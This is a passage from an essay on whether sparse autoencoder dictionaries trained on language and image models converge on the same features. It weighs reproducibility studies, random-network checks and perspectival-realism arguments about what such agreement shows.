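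Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%.

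Even 30% is far more than random directions would produce. In a space with 768 dimensions, the most similar of 32,000 random directions to a given direction would usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. Something the two runs share explains the matches, but it may be the text or the loss rather than a feature.

Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret, which is also puzzling. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as an exhaustive list of the features the network uses. Their results are strong evidence against treating a dictionary as exhaustive, but they don't show that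 the unmatched latents are artefacts, since each run may miss some real features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested a related possibility on artificial data with 80 known features. The dictionaries from SAEs with 160 latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but only 0.77 to one another. When a dictionary has more latents than there are features, it can have several good candidates for one feature, and different runs produce different ones. Two dictionaries can therefore both be nearly right and still disagree, which makes a missing match weaker evidence than the invented figure of 90% would suggest.

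On a real network, Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. The gap between this and Paulo and Belrose's 42% is smaller than it looks, partly because 0.80 is an average, while 42% is the share of latents above a threshold. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as wide, trained them on another part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Agreement also depended on how often a latent was active. The average similarity was 0.51 for latents active at most about twice per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequently active ones.

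These researchers also disagree about which SAEs are most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU encoders and a sparsity penalty than with TopK encoders, whereas Song and colleagues found the most consistency with TopK. The GPT-2 results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) agree with Paulo and Belrose's. With about 60 latents active per token, 81% of ReLU latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, compared with 52% for TopK. But the ReLU dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, and on Song and colleagues' artificial data they were also further from the true features. The most reproducible type of SAE may therefore not be the most accurate.

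For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. About half the latents recurred in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. These unstable latents were mostly rare and often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them harmed the network's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their rarity. This gives some support to the convergence argument, because SAE training doesn't require recurring latents to matter more to the network's output.

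However, the amount of agreement also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the network. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across seeds when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were. Changing this setting doesn't change the network, so the drop in stability doesn't show that the network lost its features.

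### Agreement that the method guarantees

A method can also be reproducible without finding any features. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, apart from their signs, but few researchers would take this as evidence that each direction is a feature.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random part of the data ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. The theorem assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss and that only one set of latents achieves that loss. It does not require those latents to be the network's features. In the example of the coloured shapes, they could be the nine combinations.

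The same researchers found that dictionaries can have similar performance long before their latents match. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 that had less training with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, an SAE's reconstructions were nearly as good, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the fully trained SAE. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, made dictionaries more reproducible by restricting their directions. They first grouped the activation vectors of image-recognition networks into 32,000 clusters. Each latent's direction then had to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction:

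$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j + \lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $c_j$ is a cluster centre, $w_{ij}$ is its weight, and $\lambda_i$ is the correction, whose size the researcher limits. The average similarity between runs for the image network DINOv2 rose from 0.54 with an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Some of this agreement comes from the restriction itself, because runs that use the same centres start with much more in common. In the extreme case, if a researcher used the centres themselves as the directions, every dictionary would be identical before any training. The increase from 0.54 to 0.93 is therefore not in itself a reason to think the latents are real.

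Fel and colleagues have better evidence from a test with known answers. They made images by combining four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether single latents could detect each object. For DINOv2, accuracy was about 94% with the restricted SAE and 81% with the ordinary one. The restriction does not guarantee higher accuracy, so this result gives some reason to trust the method.

### Networks that have learned nothing

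Researchers can estimate how often artefacts occur by training SAEs on a network that has no learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They used a language model to describe what activated each latent, then scored how well the description predicted the latent's activity. In many cases, especially with larger models, the scores were about as good as those for trained networks.

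The reason may be that text has structure of its own, which even a random network passes on. The word "lion" always enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for it in a network that has learned nothing about lions. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks typically responded to one or a few tokens, while latents from the deeper layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. So a good description of a latent doesn't show that the network has learned the corresponding feature.

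Agreement between runs does better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed. This is direct evidence that artefacts which would appear in any network are unlikely to recur across runs. It is less informative about artefacts that arise only when SAEs are trained on structured activations, like the nine combinations. The collapse might also have another cause, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each of these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents. If the latents mostly stood for single tokens, different runs could have ended up with different tokens.

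Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network but made the dictionary partly random (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions of latents, and 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising a concept from a single latent.

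Partly random dictionaries did about as well as ordinary ones at editing a network's output about a subject, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. A typical edit should change the output to place Paris in Japan while leaving French as the language Parisians speak. This result is a problem for applying Giere's argument about protons to latents. Giere argues that physicists could hardly use protons as tools if there were no protons, but researchers can edit a network with latents whose directions are largely random. The edits change many latents at once, so their success may show only that the latents can jointly express the right change.

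The directions in this experiment were not entirely random, since a similarity of 0.8 leaves room for some learning. Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions scored lower on editing, at about 0.6. But the restriction is strict enough to prevent much agreement. Suppose two latents start in unrelated directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ and both move as far as they can towards the same feature direction $t$, which is at right angles to both:

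$$d_1 = 0.8\,r_1 + 0.6\,t, \qquad d_2 = 0.8\,r_2 + 0.6\,t$$

Their cosine similarity is then $0.6^2 = 0.36$, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Two such dictionaries could both be useful without sharing many latents.

An instrumentalist could be satisfied with either dictionary, whereas a realist should be troubled that their latents don't match. The instrumentalist does have a practical reason to prefer latents that recur, because, as Song and colleagues mention, researchers can reuse the labels of these latents for the next dictionary. But she has no reason to think a latent is wrong because it doesn't recur.

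### Other texts and other networks

Changing the training text makes dictionaries more independent than changing only the seed. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text, some of which overlapped, and compared them in pairs. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7. With principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so similarities between the texts probably don't explain all the agreement. In a separate experiment, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every one of five wider dictionaries. Both experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the figures may differ for models that generate text.

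These results are the strongest evidence here for convergence on single latents. Peng and colleagues had derived both kinds of agreement from the assumption that a network has atomic features, and their theory also explains why agreement is incomplete. A dictionary too small for all the features should contain mainly the most common ones, and which features are common depends on the text. But all of these SAEs were trained with the same kind of loss, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison on random networks.

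They compare their result with human languages, nearly all of which have words for things like "river", "knee" and "red". The comparison also shows how the argument could fail. Languages may share a word for "river" because there are rivers, but they share a word for "red" partly because their speakers have similar eyes. SAEs trained with the same loss may likewise find similar features partly because they share that loss.

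A more independent check would compare an SAE's latents with directions found without an SAE, as Fel and colleagues did. The last layer of an image classifier has a direction for each class, such as "rabbit", and the network uses these directions to choose its answer. For each direction, the researchers found the most similar latent. With an ordinary SAE for the network ConvNeXt, the average similarity was about 0.17, even with 32,000 latents. Random directions would reach about 0.1, and the best restricted SAE reached 0.56. Ordinary latents therefore agreed poorly with directions that we know the network uses, although a class direction could combine several features.

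According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar even across different language models. This makes the similarity less likely to be an accident of training one network. But it could still come from the text, since the models learned from similar text and even random networks preserve some of its structure.

### Single latents or the spaces they span

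Two dictionaries can have no matching latents and still agree on the subspace their latents span. Suppose a network stores some property in a plane, and one dictionary has three latents for it, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any vector in the plane lies between two of these directions, so two active latents can rebuild it exactly. Another dictionary has latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which work equally well. The closest pairs across the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of $\cos 60° = 0.5$, so no latent has a match, but both sets span the same plane.

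Gerasimov and colleagues think that something like this explains many unstable latents. In a test with artificial data, they used 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Across SAE training runs, a latent for one of the 80 recurred almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run occupied roughly the same region of activation space as those from other runs.

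Whether this shows that features are real depends on the size of the region. A plane could be a feature, like the circle on which GPT-2 represents the days of the week. Different sets of latents could then describe the same plane, just as mapmakers can measure longitude from Greenwich or from Paris without disagreeing about the Earth. A realist can easily accept that if she stops treating each latent as a feature.

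The shared region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents effectively filled 59% to 65% of the dimensions, or more than 450 of 768. Even a random region of that size would contain about 60% of a typical random vector's squared length. Agreement on such a large region shows that the unstable latents are not pure noise, but it doesn't identify which properties the network represents there. The researchers also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

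A structural realist, who believes that science can discover real structures even when it is wrong about the things in them, might be satisfied with shared spaces. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) argues that if neural networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. This claim is about whether networks represent the world in similar ways, and it could be true even if SAEs described every network poorly.

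### Whether we should expect convergence

Disagreement among dictionaries need not count against realism if the philosopher Angela Potochnik is right about disagreement in science. In a review of Massimi's book *Perspectival Realism* (2022), she notes that Massimi wants to explain how different scientific communities can reach the same conclusion, which assumes that they do. But geneticists and neuroscientists who study aggression, for example, define it differently, and each definition suits the aims of its field. Potochnik suggests that realists could accept such lasting differences if they took science to give us knowledge of many overlapping patterns rather than a single set of natural kinds.

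A perspectival realist could say the same about dictionaries. A researcher who studies grammar and one who looks for signs of deception might need different latents, and both sets could pick out patterns that the network uses. This is a good defence of dictionaries that differ because researchers had different aims, but differing aims don't explain why a latent for Supreme Court citations appears in a run with one random seed and not in a run with another.

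Potochnik also asks whether communities that reach agreement really had different perspectives, or already shared so much that their differences mattered little. For SAEs, this is again the problem of independence, which is most serious when dictionaries differ only in their random seeds.

According to Potochnik, Massimi holds that convergence has no predetermined endpoint. Massimi compares inquiry to a garden of forking paths, where the paths scientists take depend on regularities in nature but also on historical accidents and negotiations between communities. Scientists can therefore come to agree without approaching a list that was fixed in advance. On this view, researchers could keep learning about a network's features without ever arriving at canonical units. Peng and colleagues' theory is more ambitious because it does have an endpoint, the complete list of atomic features.

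Giving up the endpoint makes it harder to use agreement as evidence. If negotiation can produce agreement, then agreement may be evidence about the researchers and not the network. If everyone adopted the restricted SAEs of Fel and colleagues, their dictionaries would become more alike, but only because of that decision. Massimi can answer that regularities in the world limit what scientists can successfully agree on. For a network, the relevant regularities include the effects of changing its activations, which researchers can't negotiate.

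*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly advises researchers to treat a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several. It also recommends reporting how stable latents are across seeds and testing their effects, for example by checking whether removing a latent removes the corresponding concept from the network's responses. If a latent recurred with every seed, text and type of SAE but changing it never had the expected effect on the network, its recurrence would not make it a feature.
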